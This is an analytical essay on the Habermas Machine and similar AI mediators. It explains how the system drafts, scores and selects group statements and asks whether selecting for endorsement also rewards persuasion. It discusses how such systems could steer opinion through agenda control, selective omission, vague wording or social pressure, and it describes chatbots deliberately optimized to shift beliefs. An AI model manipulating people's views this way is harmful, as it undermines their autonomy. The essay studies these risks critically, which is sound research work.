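# AI-written consensus statements as a form of persuasion

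## What AI mediators do and what counts as persuasion

An AI mediator is a system of language models that collects written opinions from the members of a group and produces a group statement, a short text meant to express what they can all accept. The best-studied one is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built and tested on several thousand people in the United Kingdom. On average, groups that used it were less divided on the issues afterwards. This may be partly because the machine's text persuaded people and partly because they found out how little they disagreed. These effects are hard to tell apart, especially without a clear definition of "persuasion".

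In a typical session of the main study in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), five people consider a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each has five minutes to write a paragraph in private, usually giving a view and some justification (the average length is 65 words). The AI uses these paragraphs to write several group statements. The five people rate how strongly they agree with each statement and how good its argument is, then rank the statements. A ranked-choice count picks the winner, and everyone privately writes a critique of it. The AI uses the critiques to write revised statements, which the group also rates and ranks. Finally, each person chooses between the winning first version and the winning revision.

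All this takes about 15 minutes. A full session covers three questions in about an hour. Participants rate their stance on the questions before the first round and again after the last. They know that an algorithm writes the statements.

The work began in 2022, when Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues further trained Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, to write statements that would win as much approval as possible from a small group (*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*). The 2024 system kept the underlying model and added the round of critiques. It was named after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. In both versions, one model writes many candidate statements, a second predicts how each member would judge them, and a rule combines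 those predictions to select one statement.

Bakker and colleagues give an example, drawn at random from the divisive questions with three opinions, about whether to lower the speed limit on roads. One participant thinks the higher limits are fine but wants some of the lower ones, in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. Another wants lower limits because fast driving pollutes, wastes fuel and kills people without saving much time. The third is mostly happy with the current limits and likes the reduced ones around schools. The model's statement begins "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate", followed by requests for stricter enforcement where there are many pedestrians and more education about how fast driving affects fuel efficiency and pollution. The statement does not adopt the second participant's policy, but it includes some of their reasons in the request for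 education.

### Why the mediator works in private

DeepMind's researchers call their system a "caucus mediator", a term from ordinary dispute resolution. Moore (1987), in *Caucus*, describes the caucus as a confidential meeting between the mediator and one party, useful for breaking a deadlock. The mediator separates the parties and restricts communication between them because this raises the chance of a settlement. *The Role of Caucusing in Community Mediation* provides some evidence that people behave differently in such meetings. Two coders observed 51 hearings at a dispute centre in western New York and found that disputants showed less direct hostility, gave more information and proposed more new alternatives in caucus than in joint sessions.

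The DeepMind researchers defend the design mostly on the grounds that it encourages candour. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out that people who never meet feel no pressure to give socially desirable answers and need not attach their names to their opinions. They acknowledge the drawback that trust and empathy have little chance to grow between people who never talk to each other.

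In Moore's account, though, the mediator usually encourages the parties to go back to talking face to face after a caucus. The Habermas Machine has no joint session to go back to, which strengthens an old complaint about caucuses. *The case for private caucus* (Jerome, 2017) relays the complaint that they keep the parties from learning each other's interests and give the mediator full control over the flow of information. In the standard protocol, a participant learns about the other four only through the machine's text. If the text gives one person's argument a full sentence and reduces another's to half a clause, the readers have no transcript to check it against.

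### Agreeing with a text and changing one's mind

Two measurements from the session, endorsement and position, are easy to confuse. Endorsement is how strongly a person agrees with a group statement after reading it. Tessler and colleagues asked participants, "do you personally agree with this statement?" A position is the person's own stance on the underlying issue, which the researchers asked about separately, before and after. The opinion shift is the change in a person's position between those two answers.

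Suppose the participant who wanted lower speed limits reads the statement above and somewhat agrees with it. This person may still want lower limits and think the text is a decent account of what three strangers can live with. Or the text may have persuaded them that the limits are fine and enforcement is the real problem. The endorsement rating is the same in both cases, so the only way to tell them apart is to ask for the participant's position again.

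In the 2022 results, participants began on different sides of the issue in about half the rounds. In 40.8% of those divided rounds, the model produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. That is an impressive rate of endorsement, but participants rated their positions only before anyone had written an opinion or read a statement. We therefore can't tell whether the model found wording that both sides could accept or narrowed the division by changing somebody's mind. The 2024 study collected position ratings a second time, which makes it possible to examine whether positions changed.

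A person can also endorse a text without believing all of it, and the developers rely on this. They define their goal as finding "common ground", a concept they take from the philosophy of language. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, starts from acceptance, which means treating a proposition as true for some reason. The simplest reason is believing it, but a person might also grant a point for the sake of argument, for example. A proposition is common ground in a group when everyone accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on.

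In Stalnaker's example, Alice tells Bob at a cocktail party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the glass holds Perrier, but he doesn't correct her because the drink doesn't matter to the conversation, and they carry on as if it were a martini. It is now common ground between them that the man is drinking a martini, even though Bob still believes the drink is Perrier.

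If group statements work like the martini example, high endorsement need not involve any persuasion. Tessler and colleagues suggest something similar: people may endorse a statement because they see it as the outcome of a fair process, while keeping their own views. This defence is reasonable, but it does not fit the actual statements and questions very well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) explains that Stalnaker treats belief as the default form of acceptance, so acceptance without belief is the unusual case. The speed-limit statement begins "We believe", and the rating question asks about personal agreement, which is much more than willingness to go along with a statement. A statement of the form "the group agrees on X but disagrees on Y", which Tessler, Evans and colleagues list as another kind of common ground, would be much closer to Stalnaker's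 idea.

### Persuasion by reasons and by other means

McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, starts from Daniel O'Keefe's definition of persuasion as a successful, intentional attempt to influence someone's mental state through communication, where that person keeps some measure of freedom. A failed attempt is only attempted persuasion, and changing someone's mind by accident is not persuasion. The freedom condition excludes coercion, indoctrination and manipulation. McKenna adds that persuasion is directional, meaning that the persuader wants attitudes to move a particular way and succeeds only if they do.

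Definitions of persuasion that require intention are hard to apply to a language model. It is unclear what it would mean for Chinchilla to intend anything, and the people who trained it intended it to produce agreement. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) avoids this problem by defining persuasion by its likely effects. AI output is rationally persuasive if the way it is generated and delivered is likely to convince people to form, strengthen or change their beliefs, preferences or behaviour, and if it does so by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. This definition suits Chinchilla because its developers selected its outputs according to how they affected readers.

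That work also uses "persuasion" as an umbrella term that includes manipulation, which it describes as influence that takes advantage of cognitive biases and mental shortcuts and so diminishes people's control over their own thinking. McKenna keeps manipulation outside persuasion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* likewise notes that writers typically distinguish it from rational persuasion and from coercion. The choice of definition matters little, but the broader one is more convenient for discussing AI mediators, since one can ask whether a text changes minds before asking whether it does so by fair means.

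One account of fair means is Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas's definition of rational persuasion, which McKenna quotes. A rationally persuades B when A brings B to adopt an attitude only by giving B reasons for it, B adopts it because B recognises at least some of those reasons, and A intends all of this. In the roads example, the participant who was happy with the current limits might read the line about fuel and pollution, find it convincing, and warm to lower limits. Setting aside the intention clause, that looks like rational persuasion, even though the argument came from another member of the group and the model only passed it on. The participant who wanted lower limits might instead give up the idea because the confident "we" makes dissent feel eccentric. Other people's agreement can be a little evidence, but this change would come mostly from social pressure. Bakker and colleagues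 saw a related risk in their own data. Raters may use the quality of a text as a stand-in for agreement with it, which would give confident or authoritative writers extra influence over the result.

The line is less clear in practice than in the example. McKenna describes a speaker who states facts plainly, apparently without spin, but picks only those that lead to the desired conclusion. Each sentence gives a genuine reason, yet the whole is still manipulative. Any group statement has to leave things out. Five paragraphs averaging 65 words contain about 325 words of opinion, and the machine's statements averaged about 126 words in the comparison with human mediators. Omitting points because the shorter version wins more approval is closer to McKenna's case than omitting them for brevity, which is harmless enough. But a text that drops a point nobody else could accept may also just be a good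 compromise.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes manipulation, which deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy, from rational persuasion, which has transparent goals and succeeds only when the evidence holds up to the person's own scrutiny. By that standard, telling participants that an algorithm wrote the text is only partly transparent. Full transparency would include telling them that the system chose the text because it predicted they would approve of it.

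### What the developers deny

Public worry about persuasive AI mostly concerns systems that argue for a stance chosen in advance, such as a campaign chatbot that argues for votes at 16 to every user. The Habermas Machine has no such assigned stance. Bakker and colleagues trained their model to write candidate statements from whatever opinions the group supplied. They write that they did not train it to adopt a particular opinion or to "persuade others of any one view".

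There is evidence that the model uses the group members' opinions. In one analysis, it wrote statements from only three or four of a group's five opinions, without the members knowing. The members left out agreed with the result less than those included, by 0.47 of a point on a seven-point scale, though both rated its quality about the same. This is hard to explain if the model pushes the same view on everybody. It could still have a milder lean common to all its statements, since half a point is not a large drop in agreement for people whose opinions were ignored.

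Still, a mediator can persuade people without favouring "any one view" at the outset. A human mediator might not care whether a couple goes on holiday to Wales or to Spain, so long as they agree. The mediator works out that agreement on Spain will be easier to reach and talks the reluctant partner into it. This is certainly persuasion, and it also meets McKenna's direction condition, because the mediator had settled on Spain before starting to talk the partner round.

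A similar doubt applies to AI mediators. Participants rate a statement after reading it, so a high score could mean that the statement matched what they already thought or that it changed their minds just before the rating. The score alone isn't enough to tell which. A system that its developers select for high scores could in principle come to rely on either. Tessler and colleagues write that they trained the machine only to maximize endorsement, and that group division fell all the same. The developers can fairly take this as a sign that good mediation brings people together without anyone trying to change their opinions, though a sceptic will say that training for endorsement gave the system an incentive to change them.

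Other critics object to the aim itself, and their objections could hold even if the machine changed no one's mind. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and Palomo Hernández's argument that choosing what to optimize already assumes a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog essay in Communications of the ACM, calls the 2024 findings statistically sound but still raises fundamental questions.

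The developers acknowledge the risk of persuasion. In a passage on misuse, the 2022 paper warns that a system able to persuade people of a particular viewpoint could learn to argue manipulatively or coercively. Tessler, Evans and colleagues write that AI should support discussion, not manipulate participants into agreement. They also report that participants surveyed in the 2024 study almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a particular viewpoint. This is good evidence against coercion but much weaker evidence against persuasion, because someone persuaded by a well-written paragraph would not have felt pressured.

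## How the Habermas Machine writes and selects a statement

The Habermas Machine writes sixteen statements for every one that a group reads. If the system favours persuasive text, that preference must come from how it drafts these candidates, predicts the members' rankings or counts the votes.

### Drafting the candidates

A 70-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla drafts 16 group statements, each based on the question and everyone's opinions. The drafts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. In the 2022 version, Bakker and colleagues also shuffled the opinions before each draft, which added variety and made it matter less whose opinion came first.

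Tessler and colleagues trained Chinchilla for the task on statements that earlier participants had rated highly for quality. The data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions in total. According to *Habermas Machine*, an online explainer that draws on the study's supplementary materials, the training took three rounds, each with new participants, and used only statements that averaged above 5 on the seven-point quality scale. The model generated these statements itself, without sample answers written by experts. The team got the first examples in 2022 by giving the original Chinchilla a prompt in the style of a citizens' jury report.

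Participants rated quality separately from agreement. Under the 2022 instructions, a good statement was clear and coherent and justified its position, whether or not the participant shared that position. Bakker and colleagues trained the writer only on the quality ratings because they wanted it to keep producing drafts with different stances to choose from in the later steps.

The drafts may not differ enough to give the group a real choice. Tessler, Evans and colleagues say that the 2024 system had no special mechanism for making the drafts diverse, beyond preventing exact duplicates. If all 16 drafts about speed limits recommend only better enforcement, voting can't select one that recommends lower limits. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, call this a new form of agenda control, because the language model shapes the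 options before voting starts. The critique round gives members some chance to ask for what is missing.

### Predicting the rankings

The reward model is a much smaller Chinchilla, with 1.4 billion parameters (the 2022 reward model had 70 billion) and an extra layer that outputs a single number. It takes the question, one draft and only one member's opinion, and the number estimates how much that member would favour the draft. With 16 drafts and five members, the model produces 80 numbers. Sorting each member's 16 numbers from highest to lowest gives that member's predicted ranking of the drafts.

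The training data were rankings by real participants, who typically had four statements to put in order. The researchers broke each ranking into pairs. Someone who ranks four statements in the order C, A, D, B supplies six comparisons: C over A, C over D, and so on. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. Write *r*(*o*, *s*) for the score of statement *s* for a person with opinion *o* on a given question. The model assumes that this person prefers statement *s*₁ to statement *s*₂ with probability

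$$P(s_1 \succ s_2 \mid o) = \frac{e^{r(o,s_1)}}{e^{r(o,s_1)} + e^{r(o,s_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(o,s_1) - r(o,s_2))}}$$

If two statements have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring statement's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible. For each pair, it reduces the loss −log *P*(preferred ≻ rejected), which is large when the model gave the rejected statement a high chance of being preferred.

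Training also included an auxiliary loss, which taught the reward model a second task, predicting whether a participant had given a statement a high or low quality rating. The model therefore learned from people's opinions of the writing as well as from their rankings. Participants gave both after reading the statements, which matters for whether the system has an incentive to persuade.

In 2022, Bakker and colleagues derived the comparisons from seven-point agreement ratings. They had participants rate every statement twice and excluded about a third of the participants for being too inconsistent. They also dropped any pair of ratings that differed by one point or less. That left 10,434 comparisons, a small number for learning strangers' preferences on thousands of political questions.

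Predictions made from a short paragraph will sometimes be wrong, and may be wrong more often for some people than for others. Blair and Larson used a prompted language model to predict how 42 people had rated statements about abortion. The predictions improved as the model received more of each person's written opinion, but their correlation with the actual ratings was fairly low even with the full text. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that a reward model may mispredict the preferences of people who are from under-represented groups or who struggle to put their views into words, and that the result would then favour articulate people. One remedy they propose is to show members their predicted rankings and let them correct mistakes.

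### Counting the votes

The system now treats the five predicted rankings as ballots and counts them with the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. A candidate that beats every other one head to head wins. Sometimes no candidate does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then considers indirect wins. A chain of wins, such as A over B and B over C, is only as strong as the win in it with the fewest voters behind it. A ranks above C if the strongest chain from A to C is stronger than the strongest chain from C to A.

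The developers wanted a rule with "independence of clones", meaning that near-copies of a candidate do not split its vote. Vote-splitting is a concern when a language model writes 16 candidates for the same task. Suppose three members prefer stricter enforcement of speed limits, two prefer lower limits, and the model has written three versions of an enforcement statement and one lower-limits statement. If everyone voted only for a favourite, the three enforcement supporters might each pick a different version, and the lower-limits statement would win with two votes. Under the Schulze method, each enforcement version beats the lower-limits statement by three votes to two, so one of them wins. The explainer *Habermas Machine* adds that the method is robust to strategic voting.

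In the main experiments, the system ran the whole procedure several times, normally to get four winners of the simulated election, and the participants ranked these themselves. The Schulze method then used their rankings to pick the statement they would critique. In the second round, the writer received the critiques along with the original opinions and the winning statement. The reward model received each participant's critique as well as their opinion, and the rest of the procedure was the same.

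### Averages, majorities and the least satisfied member

The 2022 system had no ballots. It combined the reward model's scores directly with a social welfare function, a formula from economics that turns individual levels of wellbeing into one figure for the group:

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here *u*ᵢ is the predicted agreement of member *i*, and α sets the aversion to inequality. At α = 0 the formula is the plain average, which Bakker and colleagues call utilitarian. At α = 1 the formula is undefined, and the geometric mean replaces it. Low scores count for more as α grows, and as α approaches infinity only the least satisfied member's score matters, which is the Rawlsian version, named after the philosopher John Rawls.

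Suppose that five members would rate statement A at 7, 7, 7, 6 and 2, and that all five would rate statement B at 5. The choice between them depends on the rule:

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 5.8 | 5 | A |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 5.28 | 5 | A |
| Harmonic mean (α = 2) | 4.57 | 5 | B |
| Lowest score (α = ∞) | 2 | 5 | B |
| Head-to-head vote | 4 votes | 1 vote | A |

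B overtakes A when α reaches about 1.4. The Schulze method picks A because the ballots show that the fifth member prefers B, but not that they strongly dislike A. The 2024 system therefore loses one way to protect a lone dissenter, although the finished statements may still give minority opinions fair weight.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues defend the move to rankings on the grounds that combining scores assumes a 7 from one person means the same as a 7 from another, and may reward people who exaggerate their likes or dislikes. There is also a technical reason to distrust the scores. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between one person's scores, so adding 10 to all of them would leave every prediction unchanged. The comparisons therefore can't be used to determine whose scores are higher overall. Adding 10 doesn't affect the choice if the system selects by the average, because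 it raises every draft's average equally, but it can easily change who counts as the least satisfied member.

In practice the choice of formula made little difference. Bakker and colleagues had people rate statements selected by the utilitarian, geometric-mean and Rawlsian rules, and found no reliable difference in the average or lowest agreement in a group, with one exception. The least satisfied member agreed more with the utilitarian statements than with the Rawlsian ones, even though the Rawlsian rule is meant to favour that member. The researchers suggest that the rules have similar effects because selecting by the average already raises the lowest ratings. The difficulty of comparing scores between people could also explain the result, as could a lack of variety in the drafts, since the rules can only lead to different choices between statements like A and B if the drafts include both.

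### Comparison with human mediators

Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as its mediator. The mediators received training in writing group statements and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay for statements the group preferred, but they were not professionals. In each round, the other members read one statement by the mediator and one by the machine, without a critique phase. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

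The machine's win over amateur mediators was fairly narrow, but it still shows that the task is hard for people, even with a financial incentive. The machine also takes seconds, while the mediators took minutes. Participants endorsed the machine's statements more strongly and rated them higher in quality. The odds of a higher rating were 1.54 times as great for the machine on quality and 1.36 times as great on endorsement.

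The researchers also asked 155 outsiders to judge the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more logical and more informative, better at capturing the majority's perspective, and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. They saw no difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarizing. The machine's advantage therefore seems to come more from competent, impersonal writing than from finding compromises that people miss.

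Length may also account for part of the 56% preference for the machine's statements. The mediators' statements averaged 105 words, about 20 fewer than the machine's, even though the researchers had used several pilot studies to find ways to get people to write longer statements. Length affected participants' rankings, endorsement and quality ratings. The machine's statements still received stronger endorsement after controlling for length, but that result concerns the endorsement ratings, not the 56% preference.

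The machine itself could also be biased towards length, because a reward model trained on rankings that favour longer texts will tend to score longer drafts higher. But its predictions don't depend on length alone. Bakker and colleagues found that their 2022 reward model predicted which of two statements a person would prefer better than all the simple rules they tested, including "choose the longest".

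### Revising after critiques

In the final choice, participants in three separate cohorts (1,692 people in all) chose the winning revision over the winning first statement 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. This might only mean that people who put effort into criticizing a text want to believe they improved it.

Tessler and colleagues ran another 50 groups in which everyone wrote critiques as usual, but the machine received the critiques for only some of the second-round statements. The groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, and this remained true after controlling for length. So the content of the critiques matters, not just the experience of writing them.

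This is some evidence that the machine wins approval by accommodating people, since knowing what these particular readers disliked would do little to improve a text that relied on general persuasiveness. It isn't conclusive, because knowing people's objections can also help to persuade them.

### Which part does the work

In the three main cohorts, the researchers also compared the full system with versions that lacked some of its parts. The explainer *Habermas Machine* lists four versions: the full system, the fine-tuned writer without an election, the original Chinchilla with an election, and the original Chinchilla on its own. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that the simulated election, meaning the reward model and the voting rule together, was most responsible for the statements that groups endorsed highly.

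In the 2022 study, by contrast, fine-tuning the writer increased agreement more than selection did. In a regression on the agreement ratings, fine-tuning had a coefficient of 0.40 relative to a version prompted with a few examples, and selecting the best of 16 drafts added 0.12. On unfamiliar topics, the figures were 0.35 and 0.26. One possible reason for the difference between the studies is that the 2022 study tested selection only with a fine-tuned writer, whose drafts left less room for improvement, while the 2024 study also tested it with the original model. Another is that the 2024 system had more training data.

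If the later finding is right, the machine's statements are popular mostly because of how the system chooses among them. This matters for persuasion because the model that writes the statements was trained on ratings of quality, which participants gave regardless of whether they agreed, whereas the election favours the statements that the reward model predicts people will rank highly.

The explainer describes one session from this experiment, on whether voting should be compulsory. The full system's statement won the first round. It leaned against compulsion but acknowledged its possible benefits, and it proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout, which no participant had suggested. The fine-tuned writer without an election won the second round, but by then the competing statements were nearly identical. One session is weak evidence of which version is better,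 but it does show that the machine can introduce its own proposals. A participant who comes to support the group statement may therefore be adopting an idea that came from the machine and not from anyone in the group.

### Replacing the trained models with prompts

Early evidence was against skipping the training and prompting a model newer than Chinchilla, which dates from 2022, to do the same jobs. That year, a small system with a fine-tuned 1.4-billion-parameter writer and a reward model of the same size beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla in about three out of four comparisons, though the small system benefited from training data that the larger model had generated.

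Tessler and colleagues later tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model from 2024, as a substitute for the reward model. In one test, Gemini read a member's opinion and ranked the candidate statements directly. In the other, the researchers ranked the statements by the average probability that Gemini assigned to their words. Both methods predicted people's rankings better than chance but significantly worse than the small reward model did. The explainer calls the second method "pretty strange" and its failure unsurprising. Direct ranking is the fairer test. Tessler, Evans and colleagues attribute the small model's better performance to its training on human preferences for this task.

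*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) provides newer evidence in the same direction. The researchers collected 4,500 judgments of AI-written summaries of public opinion on ten questions. Each judge first wrote an opinion, then rated how well a summary represented that opinion and how informative, neutral and useful for policy it was. The researchers trained DeBERTa, a small language model, to predict these judgments. Its predictions correlated at about 0.48 with people's judgments, compared with about 0.20 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the large prompted models they tried.

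DeBERTa had an advantage because the test covered the same ten questions as its training. Rating a summary is also not quite the same as agreeing with a group statement. Even with these caveats, the gap is large, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model and current ones may well have closed it.

Blair and Larson tested the selection step by prompting Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters, to work as a Habermas Machine. They raised the number of candidates from 1 to 50 and measured how well the chosen statement fitted the least satisfied member. To estimate this, they told a model to write from each member's viewpoint and calculated how improbable the statement was under that model, so lower scores are better. The average score was 15.54 with one candidate and 15.55 with 50. When they instead picked the draft with the best score for its least satisfied member, the average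 fell from 18.59 with one draft to 7.43 with 50.

The comparison is partly circular, since the second method selects drafts by the same measure that judges them. The second method also did better with more drafts when a different model, Llama 3.1, calculated the scores. But when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ranked the statements on behalf of each member, the two methods performed almost equally well with five drafts each. No real people rated any of the statements. A Schulze election doesn't aim to please the least satisfied member, as the example of statements A and B shows. Even so, one would expect some improvement with 50 drafts to choose from, and its absence suggests that the prompted model's predicted rankings were not very informative.

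## Whether maximizing endorsement amounts to optimizing persuasion

People may rank a group statement highly because it matches what they already thought, because it changed their minds, or because it is vague enough for them to read their own opinions into it. The Habermas Machine's reward model is trained on rankings that people gave after reading the statements, and those rankings don't separate the three reasons. Selecting for endorsement therefore also rewards persuasion, at least a little. The developers have good arguments that the effect is small, though some of these depend on the current system optimizing only weakly.

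### Fit, persuasion and vagueness

A statement asking for better enforcement of speed limits in built-up areas fits the view of someone who wrote exactly that. A well-argued case for lower limits might instead persuade this person, who would then rank it highly because they now agree with it. A statement such as "speed limits should keep people safe without causing needless delay" could please the whole group because one member would take it to mean lower limits and another would take it to mean no change. They would all endorse the statement without changing their positions or agreeing on what the limits should be.

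The reward model uses the opinion a person gave before reading a text to predict how they will rank it afterwards, so any effect the text has on the reader counts towards its score. This is hard to avoid, because people can't rank a text without reading it.

Persuasion can decide which statement the reward model learns to favor. In a hypothetical example, people with a certain opinion rate two statements on the seven-point agreement scale. Based on the views they already hold, they would give statement 1 an average of 5.0 and statement 2 an average of 4.4. Reading statement 1 doesn't change their views, but reading statement 2 raises their agreement with it by 0.9. The researchers would record 5.0 for statement 1 and 5.3 for statement 2, so the reward model would learn that people with this opinion prefer statement 2, even though it matches their original views less well.

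More generally, one can write the recorded rating as a sum:

$$\text{endorsement} = f + m + v$$

Here *f* is the fit with the reader's earlier views, *m* is the gain from moving the reader towards the text, and *v* is the gain from readers filling in vague wording with their own opinions. Statement 2 scores higher because its lead in *m* (0.9) exceeds its deficit in *f* (0.6). Training on the totals can't separate the three terms.

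How much this rewards persuasion depends on how the drafts differ. Suppose fit and persuasiveness vary independently between drafts and both follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points for fit and 0.2 for persuasiveness. If the system picks the draft with the highest total from 16 drafts, that draft will on average score about 1.0 point higher than a typical draft in fit and 0.1 higher in persuasiveness. The gain in fit is nine times as large, even though the drafts vary only three times as much in fit, because each gain is proportional to the square of the standard deviation.

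Selecting for endorsement would thus mostly improve fit if the drafts propose different things. If they all propose nearly the same thing, selection can't improve fit much, and the choice depends more on which draft is more convincing or more vague. This is a reason to want diverse drafts, besides the worry about agenda control.

Rankings complicate this slightly because people read several statements before ranking them. If statement 2 persuades someone to support lower speed limits, that person will also think better of other drafts that favour lower limits and worse of a draft that defends the current ones. Statement 2 therefore gains less of an advantage over similar drafts, but the position it argued for still benefits.

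### A system trained to persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) built a system that works much like the Habermas Machine but is openly designed to persuade. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with a language model about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which stance to argue for, and participants rated their agreement with that stance from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

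The researchers then tried to make the models more persuasive. They trained a reward model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much the user's belief would change. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies (20 in the last experiment), and the system sent the one with the largest predicted effect on the user's belief.

This selection made two open-source Llama models 2.32 percentage points more persuasive. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, went from shifting opinions by about 6 points to about 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. More advanced commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. Fine-tuning the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no significant difference (0.26 points). In both this system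 and the 2024 Habermas Machine, selection seems to have had a larger effect than fine-tuning the model that wrote the text.

| | Habermas Machine | Persuasive chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 16 statements | 12 or 20 replies at each turn |
| What the reward model predicts | How each member would rank a statement | How much the user's belief would change |
| What people supplied for training | Rankings after reading | Ratings before and after talking |
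| How the system chooses | A vote among the members' predicted rankings | The highest predicted score |
| Stance | Depends on the group's opinions | Fixed in advance |

Both systems generate candidates, score them and select one. The most important difference is the training label. A measure of belief change subtracts what the person thought beforehand, so statement 1 in the example would score 0 and statement 2 would score 0.9. A chatbot that simply agreed with everybody would score badly on belief change but could score very well on endorsement, where agreeing with people is the easiest way to get a high score.

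If persuasion optimization means training or selecting text by how far it is expected to move readers' attitudes, the chatbot clearly qualifies. Strictly speaking, the Habermas Machine doesn't, because it selects for total endorsement, and attitude change is only one part of that. But attitude change does count toward the total, and the system doesn't penalize it.

AI can now be very persuasive under favourable conditions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions, chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Among people who initially opposed the stance being argued for, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the human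 groups. The AI also raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did.

The Habermas Machine lacks much of what makes those systems persuasive. Their replies averaged 294 words, and they made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and replies of about 55 words, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A group statement of about 126 words, which mostly summarizes opinions, has little room for facts.

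But a short text can still move people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that conversations with two models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message, differences of 2.94 and 3.60 points. This implies that the messages alone moved opinion by about 7 points. Those messages argued for one side, so a balanced statement would presumably move opinion less.

When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The Habermas Machine's participants rank statements straight after reading them, when any persuasion should be close to its strongest. The training data therefore record any changes of mind at full strength, even though they may mostly wear off.

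### Evidence that the text follows the group

The Habermas Machine has no fixed stance, which is a reason not to call it a persuasion optimizer. The reason isn't decisive, because the system could still draw people towards whichever compromise looks easiest to reach, like the mediator in the holiday example.

Bakker and colleagues found better evidence in a 2022 test when they silently left some members' opinions out of the input. Those members agreed with the statements less than the others did, by 0.47 of a point (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). So the statements do reflect the opinions they are based on, and members endorse them partly because they fit their views.

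The test is less informative about how much of the endorsement comes from persuasion, because both groups of members read the same text and any persuasion that affected them equally would cancel out. If reading the statement had raised everybody's agreement by half a point, the difference between the groups would still have been 0.47.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave their persuasive chatbots personal information about users, including each user's initial attitude and written explanation of it. This added only 0.43 points to the persuasive effect. The result is limited evidence about the Habermas Machine, whose reward model relies on the same kind of information. If knowing someone's opinion does little to help change it, the reward model probably uses the opinion mainly to predict which statements will fit it.

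The developers can also argue that they fine-tuned the model that writes the drafts on statements that people rated highly for quality, not agreement. In 2022, they kept only statements with an average quality rating of at least 6 out of 7. People seem able to tell quality and agreement apart, since the members left out of the 2022 test rated quality about as highly as the others did.

This makes it less likely that the writer learned to produce persuasive drafts, but doesn't rule it out. If a statement persuades a reader, the reader will probably also think it justifies its position well, and justification was part of what participants meant to judge. Bakker and colleagues admit they don't know exactly why people prefer their model's statements. The model that also selected among drafts received more "excellent" ratings for quality than the one that didn't, so its statements may have been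 more sensible or better written.

### How much a choice among sixteen drafts can do

The selection step is also fairly weak. If one in every 1,000 drafts contains a manipulative trick, a batch of 16 independent drafts will include such a draft at most 1.6% of the time. Even a rule that always chose the manipulative draft when there was one could therefore make the trick at most 16 times as common among selected statements as among drafts.

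The same is true of any other kind of text. Write *p*(*y*) for the probability that the writer produces text *y* in a single draft, and *q*(*y*) for the probability that *y* is the statement the system finally selects. Since *y* can't win unless it is among the 16 drafts, *q*(*y*) is at most 16 *p*(*y*). A standard measure of how far selection has changed the distribution of texts is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

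$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \le \ln 16 \approx 2.77$$

The limit of 2.77 nats equals four bits, or the answers to four yes-or-no questions, which is exactly enough to identify one item out of 16. It holds for every selection rule, including one designed purely to persuade.

The result is encouraging but has some gaps. In the main experiments, participants usually ranked four winners of the simulated election, so the statement they then critiqued was one of 64 drafts. The limit for both steps together is ln 64, or about 4.16 nats, although participants made part of that choice themselves. The limit also does not cover fine-tuning, which changed the writer's drafts before any selection.

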